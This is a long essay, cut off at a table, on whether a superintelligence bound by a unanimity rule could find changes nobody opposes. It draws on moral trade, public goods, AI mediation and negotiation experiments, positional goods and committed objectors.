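Packages work best when people care about different things, because each person can give up what matters least to them. The philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill extend this to moral disagreements in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie no longer littering, and both will think the world has improved.

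Their largest example concerns outer space. Suppose most people want a good future along familiar lines, which they could have in the Milky Way alone, while a minority of total utilitarians want to create as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy, both get nearly everything they want. Groups might also trade because they differ in how soon they want resources or how much risk they will accept.

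A single thing can sometimes serve two values. Forethought calls this a hybrid good. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might together create a society whose members were both blissful and wise. Suppose each group controls one galaxy and would get a value of 1 from using it in its own way. If a galaxy put to hybrid use gives each group a fraction *h* of that value, two such galaxies give each group 2*h*, so both groups gain whenever *h* is more than a half. With *h* at 0.9, each group gets 1.8 instead of 1.

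Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would work for people who value a second galaxy as much as the first. For them, giving up a galaxy never becomes a small loss, as it is for the majority when it settles for the Milky Way. If each group has a very specific idea of the best use of a galaxy, a compromise probably achieves little of what either wants, and *h* falls below a half. Even a perfect hybrid can only double what two such groups get. Similar values can make people worse trading partners. Two people who care most about worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

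Views of this kind are unusual today, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think they may become more common as people grow very rich, because people who have satisfied all their other wants will spend the rest of their money on whichever want has no limit. If that is right, abundance would make trades between values harder, and people would do better to agree on these trades early.

Trade also makes threats possible. If Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice is indifferent to it, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he pays her. Bob may well agree to pay, but he would have been better off if Alice had never existed. Their agreement is unanimous only because the threat has become part of the baseline. A superintelligence searching for deals that everyone would accept would find many like this one unless its instructions ruled them out.

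### Goods that everyone values a little

Hybrid goods get harder to find as they have to satisfy more values, but a good that everyone values gets more attractive as more people contribute to it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* illustrates this with a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill his galaxy with simulated copies of himself, which only he values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. He values a galaxy of copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good.

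Left to themselves, all the owners choose copies. If they all switch to the shared good, each gives up copies worth 1,000 to him and gets a million galaxies' worth of the shared good, which he values at 1 per galaxy. Each ends up a thousand times better off by his own standards, without becoming less selfish or changing his mind about anything.

However, each owner would do even better if only the others switched. The table shows what an owner gets in each case.

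| | He keeps his galaxy for copies | He funds the shared good |
|---|---|---|
| No one else funds it | 1,000 | 1 |
| Everyone else funds it | 1,000,999 | 1,000,000 |

Whatever the others do, he gains 999 by keeping his galaxy for himself. Economists call this the free-rider problem. It applies to ordinary charity too. Milton Friedman observed in 1962 that people might be willing to help relieve poverty provided everyone else did.

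A unanimity rule would remove the temptation in this simple case. If the deal takes effect only when all million owners sign, an owner who refuses gets 1,000 instead of a million, so he signs. But suppose a few owners care nothing for the shared good. Each would lose 1,000 and gain nothing, so they refuse, and everyone else loses the deal. The rest could let these owners keep their galaxies, but then anyone could pretend not to care and keep his too. This is like the factory problem, except that people understate a benefit instead of exaggerating a loss. Forethought points out that with advanced technology people might not have to pretend, since they could alter themselves to stop valuing the shared good.

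Forethought's researchers were at first optimistic that voluntary contracts could solve the free-rider problem. They now find it "surprisingly hard to escape" and put more hope in governments that tax everyone to fund goods that people vote for. A tax could have unanimous support if every taxpayer gained from it, but in practice it would also fall on people who don't value what it buys. Taxation therefore gives up unanimity to get most of the benefit.

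The thousandfold gain also depends on people spending more on the shared good when an agreement makes it cheaper. Many donors today seem to give a fixed share of their income whatever their money achieves, and the galaxy owners might do the same. A large group may also share a goal that appals other people. For example, Forethought mentions that people might join forces to punish wrongdoers excessively.

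### What AI mediators have achieved

Existing AI systems have carried out small searches of this kind. The best known is the Habermas Machine, a mediator made of language models. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments on it with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member wrote an opinion in private, and one model turned the opinions into a batch of possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the statements, and the system used these predictions to simulate an election. Members then voted on the leading statements and criticised the winner, and the machine revised it using their criticisms.

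To compare the machine with people, the researchers set up 75 groups in which one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing a statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. In other groups, the majority's lead over the minority grew by about eight percentage points on average, though it shrank on some topics. It didn't grow in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

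That is a real increase in agreement, but more than 60% of these five-person groups remained divided. Larger groups would agree unanimously much less often. If each person independently had an 83% chance of ending up on the more popular side, five people would all do so about 39% of the time, but a hundred people would all do so about once in 124 million tries. Participants also did not have to live with the result. Tessler and colleagues note that people may endorse a statement because it describes the disagreement fairly, which is different from agreeing to a policy. When a representative sample of 200 people used the machine, their views on Brexit did not shift.

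Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, consider how to go beyond groups of five. They worry that a system searching for statements a huge group would endorse might produce bland ones. Any search for something nobody opposes carries this risk, since the easiest way to avoid objections is to change nothing. They suggest working upwards in stages instead. A thousand residents could sit at a hundred virtual tables of ten, and the machine would look for common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, and finally across the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every stage. However, someone who reluctantly accepts their table's statement may well object to the final one, so strict unanimity would still require going back to everyone at the end.

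Some people may not want an AI mediator. A study described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) found that people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Under a unanimity rule, each of those sceptics would have a veto.

### What AI negotiators have achieved

Other researchers have let AI systems bargain on people's behalf. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Players took turns proposing swaps of coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them. In one version an AI advisor recommended moves, in another an AI coach commented on the player's own ideas, and in a third the player could hand the decision to an AI delegate. All three used the same model.

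Only the delegate significantly raised the group's total gains, but 19% of players liked that version best, compared with 44% who preferred the advisor. The AI's proposals were better than the players' own in every version, but people who kept the final say often changed or ignored them. Zhu and colleagues call this a human filter. It complicates combining AI search with unanimity, because people gave or withheld their consent through the same filter that reduced the gains.

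Handing over that decision has its own risks. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that, in a similar game, language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers, while humans made concessions out of a sense of fairness. When an agent accepts nearly everything, agreement is easy to reach but much less informative.

Agents can also fail to find good deals even when they agree easily. *Mind or Message?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 160 pairs of AI agents negotiated over several issues at once. They reached agreement 96.2% of the time, after about six turns, but only 0.7% of the agreements were Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative would have made one side better off without hurting the other. The average deal wasted 20.5% of the value the two sides could have shared. Agents that disclosed their interests honestly did almost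 as badly, so dishonesty was not the main reason. Most deals missed the best result even on an issue where the two sides' interests were compatible.

In the most realistic test, *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had its Claude models interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The models then haggled with one another over the employees' real belongings, without checking back with them, and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One participant ended up with the same snowboard he already owned, which leaves it unclear how well the model had understood his preferences.

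Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which each person was randomly assigned a stronger or a weaker model. The stronger one got $2.68 more when selling a given item and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. People didn't notice the difference, and rated both models' deals as almost equally fair. If this happened in a vote on a major change, everyone might consent through their agents while the people with weaker agents gave up much more than they needed to.

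None of these experiments involved a superintelligence, and most used models that newer ones have since surpassed. Better models might well eliminate the wasted value in *Mind or Message?*, but they would help less with people who want to keep the final say or who cannot tell when their agent has let them down. Each negotiation also involved only a few people at a time, and in the chip game a trade needed the consent of only two of the three players. So none of the experiments shows AI finding terms that everyone in a large group accepts.

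### When only people can confirm the answer

In 2026 AI systems settled several long-standing open problems in mathematics, some of them by finding counterexamples among far more possibilities than anyone could try one by one. The number of possible changes is therefore not enough reason to think a superintelligence couldn't find one that nobody opposes, if one exists.

A mathematician can check a counterexample with a calculation, but the only full test of whether anyone opposes a change is to ask everyone it affects, which is slow. If everyone judged the same ten options each day, humanity would get through 3,650 in a year, about as many as blind search needs for a group of twelve. A superintelligence would therefore have to test most options against predictions of what people would accept, as the Habermas Machine does, and ask people about only the best candidates.

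Small errors in those predictions add up. If a model is right about each person 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it is right about all of a hundred people only 37% of the time. Choosing among many options makes this worse, because the top-ranked option out of a million may rank first mainly because the model overrates its appeal. The system could learn from each refusal and try again, but people might tire of answering long before it succeeded.

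People might also be unable to judge what the search had found. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks how anyone could sensibly instruct an AI whose options lie beyond human concepts. Since no human can give an example of such an option, he imagines humans who serve ants. In one story, the humans may take only actions that the ants can recognise. When a deadly fungus strikes, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In another, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides to send some ants off at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster, although no ant has agreed to this or could.

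Conitzer is writing about controlling AI, not voting rules, but the same choice arises for a search that depends on consent. If people vote only on options they understand, the search has to leave out the rest, however good they are. If the system instead acts on extrapolated preferences, meaning what people would want after learning more and reflecting longer, it replaces their agreement with its own interpretation of those preferences.

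People often consent to things they can't explain. Most patients don't know how an antifungal works, but they know what it is like to be cured, and they can ask others who have taken it. Many changes might be like this, with complicated means and simple effects. Cases are harder when people have no concept of the effect either. In one of Conitzer's stories, humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies start breeding anteaters for the purpose, and the ants cannot grasp what an anteater farm is. A voter in the ants' position could approve a plan he would hate if he understood it.

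Conitzer also considers a milder possibility, in which a superintelligence understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still "usefully weigh in on decisions", given a lot of effort and help. He doubts that the limit of intelligence is so close to the human level, given how recently humans appeared. But unanimity requires only an option that nobody wants to block, not the best one, so even a much more capable system could limit its search to changes that people can understand.

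## Why growth cannot give everyone more rank or exclusivity

Only one runner can win a race, however rich people become and however many options a machine examines. Economists call a good positional if its value to its owner depends on others having less of it or ranking lower. One person can get more of such a good only if someone else gets less, so growth can't supply more of it to everyone.

John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that growth would free people from want, but he made an exception for the wish to feel superior to others. He thought this wish might be insatiable, because the richer everyone becomes, the more a person needs in order to stand out.

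The economist Fred Hirsch developed a theory of this problem in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). One person in a crowd can see better by standing on tiptoe, but if everyone does it, nobody gains. Hirsch thought education often works like this. A degree helps someone get a good job when few other applicants have one, but once most do, employers ask for a higher degree. He argued that as people get richer, a growing share of what they want is limited in this way. Factories can keep making more furniture, but the number of top jobs and secluded houses hardly grows, so people spend more and more of their new wealth competing for them.

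Robert Frank, another economist, developed the argument in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985). If people care how their houses and cars compare with their neighbours', they will spend too much on these and too little on things that neighbours don't see, such as savings. Each purchase makes other people's possessions look worse, so they buy more too. *Are Positional Externalities Different?* argues that this competition imposes "large and tangible economic costs", as well as hurt feelings, on people who can't easily avoid them. For example, a family that doesn't keep up may no longer be able to afford a house near a good school.

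### Rank, exclusivity and natural scarcity

A superintelligence could do less about rank than about other positional goods, because no technology can make more than one person the richest in town or the best violinist in an orchestra.

Exclusivity is the appeal of having something that other people want and can't get. The thing itself may be easy to make. A machine could copy an art print for almost nothing, for example, so the print stays scarce only if someone decides to stop copying it. Abundance threatens exclusivity because the owner of a rare print loses that appeal when everyone else gets one.

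People can want the same naturally scarce thing without comparing themselves with others. Two families may want to live on the same spot on a beach without caring who is richer. The economist Philip Trammell gives more examples in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), including historical artefacts and cleared flight paths for private jets. These conflicts are closer to the dam that harmed the fisherman. One family may accept money or another beach, and a better search may find a beach it likes just as much. A family whose ancestors are buried there may refuse both, but out of attachment to the place rather than a wish to be ahead.

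### The arithmetic of rank

One simple measure of a person's standing is the number of people below him minus the number above him. Among three villagers with different amounts of wealth, the standings are 2, 0 and −2. Each pair of villagers adds 1 to the richer one's standing and subtracts 1 from the poorer one's, or changes neither if they are equally wealthy. The total is therefore zero in any group, however large or rich it is.

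Suppose people voted only on the basis of their standing. A proposal would pass only if nobody's standing fell, and because total standing is fixed, nobody's could rise either. Ten people of unequal wealth could be ranked in 3,628,800 orders, but the only one nobody would oppose is the current order. A superintelligent search would not help because there is no other acceptable order to find.

But by the same arithmetic, if everyone's wealth increases a thousandfold, everyone's rank stays the same, so people who care about rank have no reason to object to the growth. Drexler relied on this when he imagined ending poverty while everyone kept their place, though he concedes that growth only partly eases the concern for rank.

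A concern for rank can even make some agreements easier. If everyone on a street spends heavily to have the grandest house, they could all halve that spending, keep the same ranking and use the money for something else. *Are Positional Externalities Different?* proposes a similar remedy, modelled on pollution charges.

Growth is harder to agree on when it changes people's rank. Suppose the miller has 100, the farmer 60 and the fisherman 50. New nets would bring the fisherman 20 more and put him ahead of the farmer. If the farmer cares enough about not being the poorest, he will object. Paying him 11 would give him 71 and put him ahead again, but then the fisherman would be back in last place with 70. One of them has to be last, whoever provides the money. The fisherman might still accept because he would be 20 richer than before, even though he would not rise in rank.

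Even compensation for a loss unrelated to rank can change who ranks above whom. Suppose a miller wants a dam that would bring him 30, and a fisherman would want 15 in compensation for the damage to the river he loves.

| Wealth | Before the dam | Fisherman receives 15 | Farmer also receives 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | 100 | 115 | 109 |
| Farmer | 60 | 60 | 66 |
| Fisherman | 50 | 65 | 65 |

The payment to the fisherman moves him above the farmer, who did not object to the dam before but now has a reason to. A second payment restores the order and raises the bill from 15 to 21. In a large town where many people have similar wealth, one large payment could move its recipient past a thousand others, each of whom would then have a complaint.

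The miller could avoid this by paying the fisherman in something his neighbours don't count as wealth, such as a private stretch of river or more free time. That would work only as long as the neighbours didn't start comparing those things too.

### What unanimity would preserve

A unanimity rule would therefore tend to preserve whatever ranking existed when people adopted it. Everyone could get richer, but nobody could overtake a person who minded being overtaken and refused to sell their place.

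People seem to resist letting those below them catch up. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) cites a finding by Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues that opposition to raising the minimum wage was strongest among people earning just above it. Many of these workers would lose no pay if the minimum rose, but people who had earned less would now earn the same as them.

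Freezing the order does the clearest harm where the order was unjust. Stevenson's *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* describes how many men had built their identity around providing for a family, and how women's entry into jobs long closed to them helped disrupt that identity. Under a unanimity rule, a man who felt this loss and refused any compensation could have kept those jobs closed to women. An aristocrat could likewise have blocked the end of his privileges. A defender of unanimity might reply that losing an unfair advantage shouldn't count as a loss. That seems right, but it brings back Wicksell's difficulty, because people would first have to agree on a fairer baseline.

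Advanced AI would also disrupt some rankings just by existing. Stevenson compares it to the engines that made physical strength less valuable as a source of status, and notes the fear that it could replace every human skill. A government could use taxes and transfers to keep surgeons richer than nurses, but it would find it much harder to preserve the respect surgeons get for doing what nobody else can do.

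### Buying and selling rank

People differ in how much they care about rank, so some of them can trade it. Frank's *Interdependent Preferences and the Competitive Wage Structure* analyses an example inside ordinary firms. Suppose one worker produces 100 for a firm and another produces 60, but the firm pays them 90 and 70. The more productive worker gives up 10 to outrank his colleague, who receives an extra 10 for accepting the lower rank. If either disliked the bargain, he could join a firm where everyone produced the same as he did and was paid what they produced.

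Henderson, in *Status Over Money, Money Over Status*, compares the resulting pattern of pay to a progressive income tax. Frank shows that this hidden market for rank is a Pareto improvement on paying all workers exactly what they produce. High rank goes to those willing to pay most for it, and the people below them accept lower rank because their pay compensates them for it.

The market works because workers can choose their colleagues. Friedman's *Robert Frank, Status, and Income Redistribution* describes how Frank later used this analysis to justify redistribution by government. But a taxpayer who cares little for his high rank and would rather keep the money can't opt out by moving to another firm. He would have to leave the country, and if the ranking is global, he can't opt out at all.

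In *The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status*, Becker, Murphy and Werning (2003) model an explicit market where people buy and sell status positions like houses. They show that a single "status good" could produce the same result if a social norm gave higher status to people who consumed more of it. They also assume that status makes extra consumption more enjoyable, which affects how much risk people want to take.

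In a simple example, two people each have 10 units to consume, and only one of them can hold a high position. A person's welfare is the square root of what they consume, and holding the position doubles that welfare.

| How they settle it | Welfare of the holder | Welfare of the other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for the position | 6.3 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| One buys it from the other for 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
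| Toss a coin for the position and 6 in money | 8 | 2 | 5 |

At a price of 6, neither would rather be in the other's place, so a sale leaves them equally well off. But both would do better on average by gambling for the position, and best by staking money as well. They could therefore unanimously agree to a gamble that would leave them very unequal. In the case for sharing AI's benefits early, by contrast, both parties preferred a guaranteed half to an even chance of most of the total.

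Both methods work most easily for a new position that nobody owns. Reassigning an existing position would require its holder to agree to sell or stake it, and he might demand a lot in return. After the gamble, the loser has good reason to want the terms changed, but the winner can veto any change.

Abundance might also make rank impossible to buy, as it can with other losses, once extra wealth adds too little welfare to make up for them. Suppose losing a place lowers someone's welfare by 0.1. On the flatter curve that made sharing look attractive, where welfare from wealth *x* is 1 − 0.5/*x*, a person with a wealth of 1 would sell his place for 0.25. With a wealth of 4 he would want 16, and with 5 or more he would refuse any sum, because money could no longer add 0.1 to his welfare. So people whose preferences make them least greedy for a larger share would also be least willing to sell their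 rank once they are rich.

### Many ladders instead of one

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested another way around the limit on how many people can rank high in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought people judge their abilities by comparison with others. In his example, a man in an isolated village sinks 15 basketball shots out of 150, while his neighbours sink only one each. He thinks he is very good until a professional arrives. Nozick concluded that making people equal on one scale would only make them care about another. He preferred a society with many scales and no general agreement about which matter most.

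Simple arithmetic supports his view up to a point. If abilities were unrelated from one pursuit to the next, 63% of people would be in the top 1% in at least one of 100 pursuits. With about 2,300 pursuits, the expected number of people who never reached the top 1% would be less than one in a population of 8.3 billion. A superintelligence might invent thousands of sports, crafts and games and help people find the ones that suit them. Standing within each pursuit would still sum to zero, but everyone could give most weight to the one where they did well.

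But abilities are correlated, so the same people would come near the top of many rankings. People also want respect from those who don't share their hobby, and the best player of an obscure game may get little of it. Wealth and political power are harder to ignore than skill at a game, because those who have them can affect everyone else's life. Someone could also veto the move to many rankings, because a person at the top of the one ranking that everybody admires would lose status if people began to admire other things.

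### How much people care about standing

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published the best-known survey on this question in 1998. They asked 257 students, staff and faculty at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between pairs of imaginary worlds. In one pair, they would earn $50,000 a year in the first world while others earned $25,000, and $100,000 in the second while others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both. According to Harvard Magazine, 48% preferred the first world, where they would earn half as much but more than everyone else.

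If respondents had been voting on a move from the first world to the second, nearly half would have objected to a change that doubled their income. But the move would also have multiplied other people's incomes by eight, taking respondents from the top to the bottom. If everyone's income had doubled, they would have kept their rank. The survey therefore measures how much people mind losing rank, and gives no reason to think they would oppose growth that preserved it.

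The answers also varied by type of good. The blog post *Mea Culpa* quotes Solnick and Hemenway's conclusion that attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and holiday time was the least positional. In their 2005 follow-up, health and safety were among the least positional. This is encouraging because longer, healthier lives are among the main things people hope to get from advanced AI.

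Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman found less of a contrast between goods in *How Much do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (2005). People in their study cared about relative standing even for holidays and insurance, and about absolute amounts even for cars and housing. If few goods are purely positional, most people who lose rank also gain something from being richer, so it may be possible to compensate them for the loss.

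Survey answers about imaginary worlds are easy to doubt. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that they depend on how the question is framed and what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real rather than relative income. For example, many people leave a respected job at home for a lower-status one abroad that pays more, although some may still compare themselves with the neighbours they left behind.

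Stevenson's evidence on happiness also counts against the idea that only rank matters. Reported well-being rises with the logarithm of income about as strongly between countries as within them. Richer people within a country have both more money and a higher rank, while people in a richer country have more money on average but no higher average rank among their compatriots. If well-being depended mostly on rank, income would make much more difference within countries than between them. But growth does not always make people happier. The share of Americans who say they are very happy has fallen since the early 1990s, which Stevenson attributes partly to loneliness and partly to so much of the growth going to the rich.

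Norway's tax records had long been public, but in 2001 they became easy to search online, so people could look up what their neighbours and colleagues earned. This gave researchers a rare chance to study real income comparisons rather than survey answers about imaginary worlds. In *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, Perez-Truglia (2020) analysed surveys from 1985 to 2013, partly by comparing people with better and worse internet access. He found that transparency widened the happiness gap between richer and poorer people by 29% and the life satisfaction gap by 21%.

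If the happiness gap was 1 before the records went online and 1.29 afterwards, transparency accounts for about 22% of the later gap, and the rest was already there. Publishing the records didn't make anyone richer or poorer that day, so this is good evidence that people care how their income compares with others'. Some of the effect may come from people treating a neighbour differently once they know his income, rather than from envy or pride.

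Norway's experience suggests that societies could reduce the pain of low rank by making rank harder to see. But if publication made the rich happier and the poor less happy, then under a unanimity rule the poor could have vetoed it, and once it had happened the rich could veto any reversal. Even a modest wish to do better than others can't come true for everyone. The University of Vermont, describing a later survey by Solnick, sums up what Americans want as being "just ahead of the Joneses", but their neighbors presumably want to be ahead too.

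### Wanting what others cannot have

Alex Imas and Kristof Madarász tested whether people value a thing more when others want it and can't get it. In their first experiment, 118 people in groups of four, six or eight could buy a T-shirt that existed only for the study. Each person wrote down the most they would pay, and everyone whose figure was above a randomly drawn price got a shirt, so people weren't competing with each other. In some groups, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one, two or three members from buying. The rest would pay a median of $5, compared with $2.50 in groups where everyone could buy.

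A later online experiment with 446 people helped identify the reason. Each participant could buy a print of a painting and knew that coin tosses might bar up to three others from buying one. Some participants learned that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did. Their starting bid was about $3.70, and they bid 68 cents more on average when three people might be barred than when only one might be. Participants who learned that the others wanted the print less showed no such increase.

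In the group facing keen rivals, 51% of people raised their bids as more people faced exclusion, 29% didn't change them and 20% lowered them. This preference is common but far from universal. The sums were also small, and paying an extra dollar for a rare print is very different from vetoing a change that would make everyone rich.

Still, businesses have a reason to cultivate exclusivity. In another experiment, 100 people said what they would pay for a print if everyone could buy it, and what they would pay if only 60 of them, chosen at random, could. The median rose from $4 to $6. Imas and Madarász calculated that a seller would make more profit by turning away 40% of the customers, provided each print cost at least $2 to supply.

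Whether compensation can overcome exclusivity depends on how many people enjoy the exclusivity. In Imas and Madarász's model, an owner gets the value he places on the thing itself, plus a fraction of how far the highest value among excluded people exceeds his own. Suppose an owner values a print at 4, the only person without one values it at 9, and the fraction is 0.4. The owner's enjoyment is then 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 6. If the other person gets a copy, the owner's enjoyment falls by 2 and the other person gains 9, so the other person can easily compensate the owner for consenting.

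Now suppose ten people own the print. Each loses 2 when the last outsider gets a copy, 20 in total, while the newcomer still gains only 9. He can't compensate them all, even if the copy costs nothing to make. With these numbers, admitting him is a net loss once there are five owners. Exclusive clubs are therefore harder to open by agreement than exclusive possessions. Imas and Madarász estimated the fraction at about 0.9 in their first experiment, which would make agreement even harder, but they put little weight on the figure.

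### Machines as admirers and rivals

One possible solution is to let machines take the low positions. If everyone could outrank many artificial competitors and own things that artificial admirers wanted but lacked, no human would need to lose.

In the experiments, shutting out people who wanted the print less added nothing to its appeal, so a machine admirer that only acted disappointed might add nothing either, at least for owners who knew it was acting. If the machine really wanted the print and suffered from not having one, a fair rule would have to count its loss too, and the machine might deserve a veto.

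Artificial rivals have a similar weakness. Adding 30 machines at the bottom of the village's wealth ranking would put 30 more rivals below every villager, but the fisherman would still have two people above him. He would feel better only if he cared about the machines as much as he cared about the miller. Chess engines have long been far better than any human player, but Trammell points out that people still spend more to watch humans play. They seem to rank humans separately, which helps human champions keep their status but also suggests that few people would take much pride in beating a machine built to lose. A more thorough version would give each person a private world full of artificial rivals he couldn't tell from people. Many would refuse to enter one, and those who entered without knowing what it was would not have consented.

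### What people will want when everything else is cheap

Hirsch's prediction matters more if AI makes most other goods nearly free. In his 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that spending will move towards things whose value depends on a human having made or provided them. He compares this with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. As food got cheaper and incomes rose, people spent a larger share of their money on other things. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education.

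Part of Imas's explanation is that people never get enough of exclusivity, because it depends on comparison. In a study with Graelin Mandel, he found that people valued a human-made artwork 44% more when it was one of a kind than when it was one of many copies. For AI-generated art, the premium was only 21%, apparently because people assume a machine could always make another. If Imas is right, abundance would make people care relatively more about things that machines can't multiply, and offers of machine-made goods would do less to win their consent.

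Trammell doubts that human-made goods will keep a large share of spending. He suggests that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend nearly all their income on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost none of their income on singers, mainly because inventors kept coming up with new things to want, such as cars and smartphones. The original Coca-Cola had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today. Nobody else can sell the identical drink, but companies invented other drinks that people also liked.

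If inventors have usually found substitutes for what was in short supply, a superintelligence should find many more. Fewer people would then insist on one particular beach, which would make it easier to reach agreement about naturally scarce things. But the past success of substitutes doesn't settle how people feel about human company. Imas replies that machine-made shirts and chairs displaced craftsmen while most households were still short of money, and that people's choices may change once they are rich enough.

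Substitutes help less when people care about their share of something. Trammell calls things like weapons, lawyers and marketing "contest goods", because their value depends on how much the other side has. If both sides in a lawsuit double their spending on lawyers, neither gains an advantage. Both could benefit from agreeing to halve their spending, but no agreement can let both win.

Trammell expects rich people to compete for status at first by bidding up the prices of scarce goods. But those who buy monuments and large entourages will fall behind those who invest, so over time more of the world's wealth will belong to people who compete to own the most. In principle, two people racing to own the most capital could be enough to send nearly all income to capital owners. New wealth could not settle their contest, so one of them would have to accept second place in return for something he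 wanted more than being first.

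## Why a few committed objectors might block every change

A person who wants to come first may settle for second place if the offer is good enough, but a committed objector prefers the baseline to a change whatever anyone offers him in return. Under a unanimity rule, one such person can block the change permanently. Thomas Cederborg, who researches what would happen if an AI successfully pursued the goals its designers gave it, argues that any population of billions will include people like this. He thinks their demands would conflict so completely that a superintelligence required to leave nobody worse off could do nothing.

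### An AI that must leave nobody worse off

Cederborg was responding to a proposal by the AI researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), davidad described thirteen problems and how his research plan might handle each. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) still used the list to classify research projects.

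The thirteenth problem concerns fairness. davidad wrote that people who use powerful AI to change the course of the world should propose something "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". He also argued, on practical grounds, that engineers and governments would find it easier to work together if nobody had to hide their goals.

davidad's method for choosing among plans started from a decision by one randomly chosen person, and Cederborg objected that this person might be a fanatic who wanted heretics tortured. davidad replied that the person could choose only among Pareto improvements, with "no superintelligence" as the baseline. Torture would leave its victims worse off than that baseline, so nobody could choose it. Cederborg agreed that this restriction was an important difference, but he thought it left nothing to choose from.

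### Bob and Dave

Cederborg's main example is a man called Bob, who believes that heretics deserve punishment and that a mind as powerful as a superintelligence has a duty to punish them. If it didn't, Bob would consider it unethical, and he would rather have no superintelligence than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world. Bob considers Dave a heretic, and Dave refuses to be punished.

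An AI that punished Dave would leave him worse off than the baseline, and one that spared him would leave Bob worse off, by Bob's own preferences. Dave also goes unpunished in the baseline, but Bob prefers the baseline because nobody there has both the power to rule the world and, in Bob's view, the duty to punish Dave. So no AI powerful enough to rule the world would be a Pareto improvement for both.

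Bob objects on principle, whereas the fisherman who demands 17 for his consent to a dam is bargaining and will take less if he has to. Cederborg compares Bob's judgement to calling someone a murderer. A man who has killed remains a murderer however much good he does later, and Bob would still consider an AI that spares heretics unethical even if it cured every disease and made him rich. Cederborg allows that Bob might think a big enough cheque could make up for almost any other wrong.

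Cederborg builds Bob's strange-sounding views from common attitudes. Many people believe that ability brings duties, and would condemn someone who saw a serious crime and could safely have called the police but didn't. Many think badly of anyone who is on good terms with a wicked person. Many care who holds power, regardless of what they themselves would get. Some believers say that heretics deserve to burn in hell, and Cederborg assumes that at least a few of them mean it.

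Economists can usually ignore committed objectors. Cederborg imagines an economist called Erik, who says his policy would leave everyone better off. If someone pointed out that it would improve heretics' lives, and so displease people who want heretics to burn, Erik would probably answer that economic policy isn't meant to satisfy people like that. He can dismiss them in an ordinary political debate, but a unanimity rule would give each of them a veto.

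### Gregg and Jeff

Bob would probably let the villagers build their dam, since it has nothing to do with who rules the world. In a comment on davidad's list, Cederborg gave a stronger version of the argument, which rules out even small improvements. In it, two men, Gregg and Jeff, are so committed to hurting heretics that they count any improvement in a heretic's life as a change for the worse. They disagree about who the heretics are, but everyone is a heretic to at least one of them, so at least one of them would object to any improvement in anyone's life.

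Suppose Gregg and Jeff belong to different churches, and each objects to any change that helps a heretic, meaning anyone outside his own church. Nobody belongs to both churches, so everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. If a dam helps a miller, Gregg or Jeff will object. Even a change that helped only Gregg would fail, because Jeff considers him a heretic.

Cederborg imagines an extreme baseline in which an AI makes everybody feel as though they are on fire. Relieving one person's pain would still not be a Pareto improvement, because Gregg or Jeff would prefer that person to keep suffering. Nobody would propose this baseline, but the rule would block changes to it just as it would for any other. Cederborg accepts that people like Gregg and Jeff would have to be far more extreme than Bob, and therefore rarer.

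Objectors can block each other without being hateful. In another of Cederborg's examples, ancient Egyptian builders reused the stones of a ruined temple for a newer one, which later collapsed too. Intef believes that anyone who can rebuild the older temple from those stones must do so, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. Either demand would be easy to meet alone, and hardly anyone else would mind. But each man would rather have no superintelligence than one that failed in this duty. A superintelligence could make perfect copies of the stones, which would satisfy many people in their position, but not someone who insists on the originals.

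### How rare committed objectors would have to be

Suppose each of *N* people has the same small chance *p* of being a committed objector, independently of everyone else. The chance that there are no committed objectors is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is very close to *e*⁻ᵖᴺ. The table applies this to a population of 8.3 billion.

| Frequency of committed objectors | Expected number | Chance that there are none |
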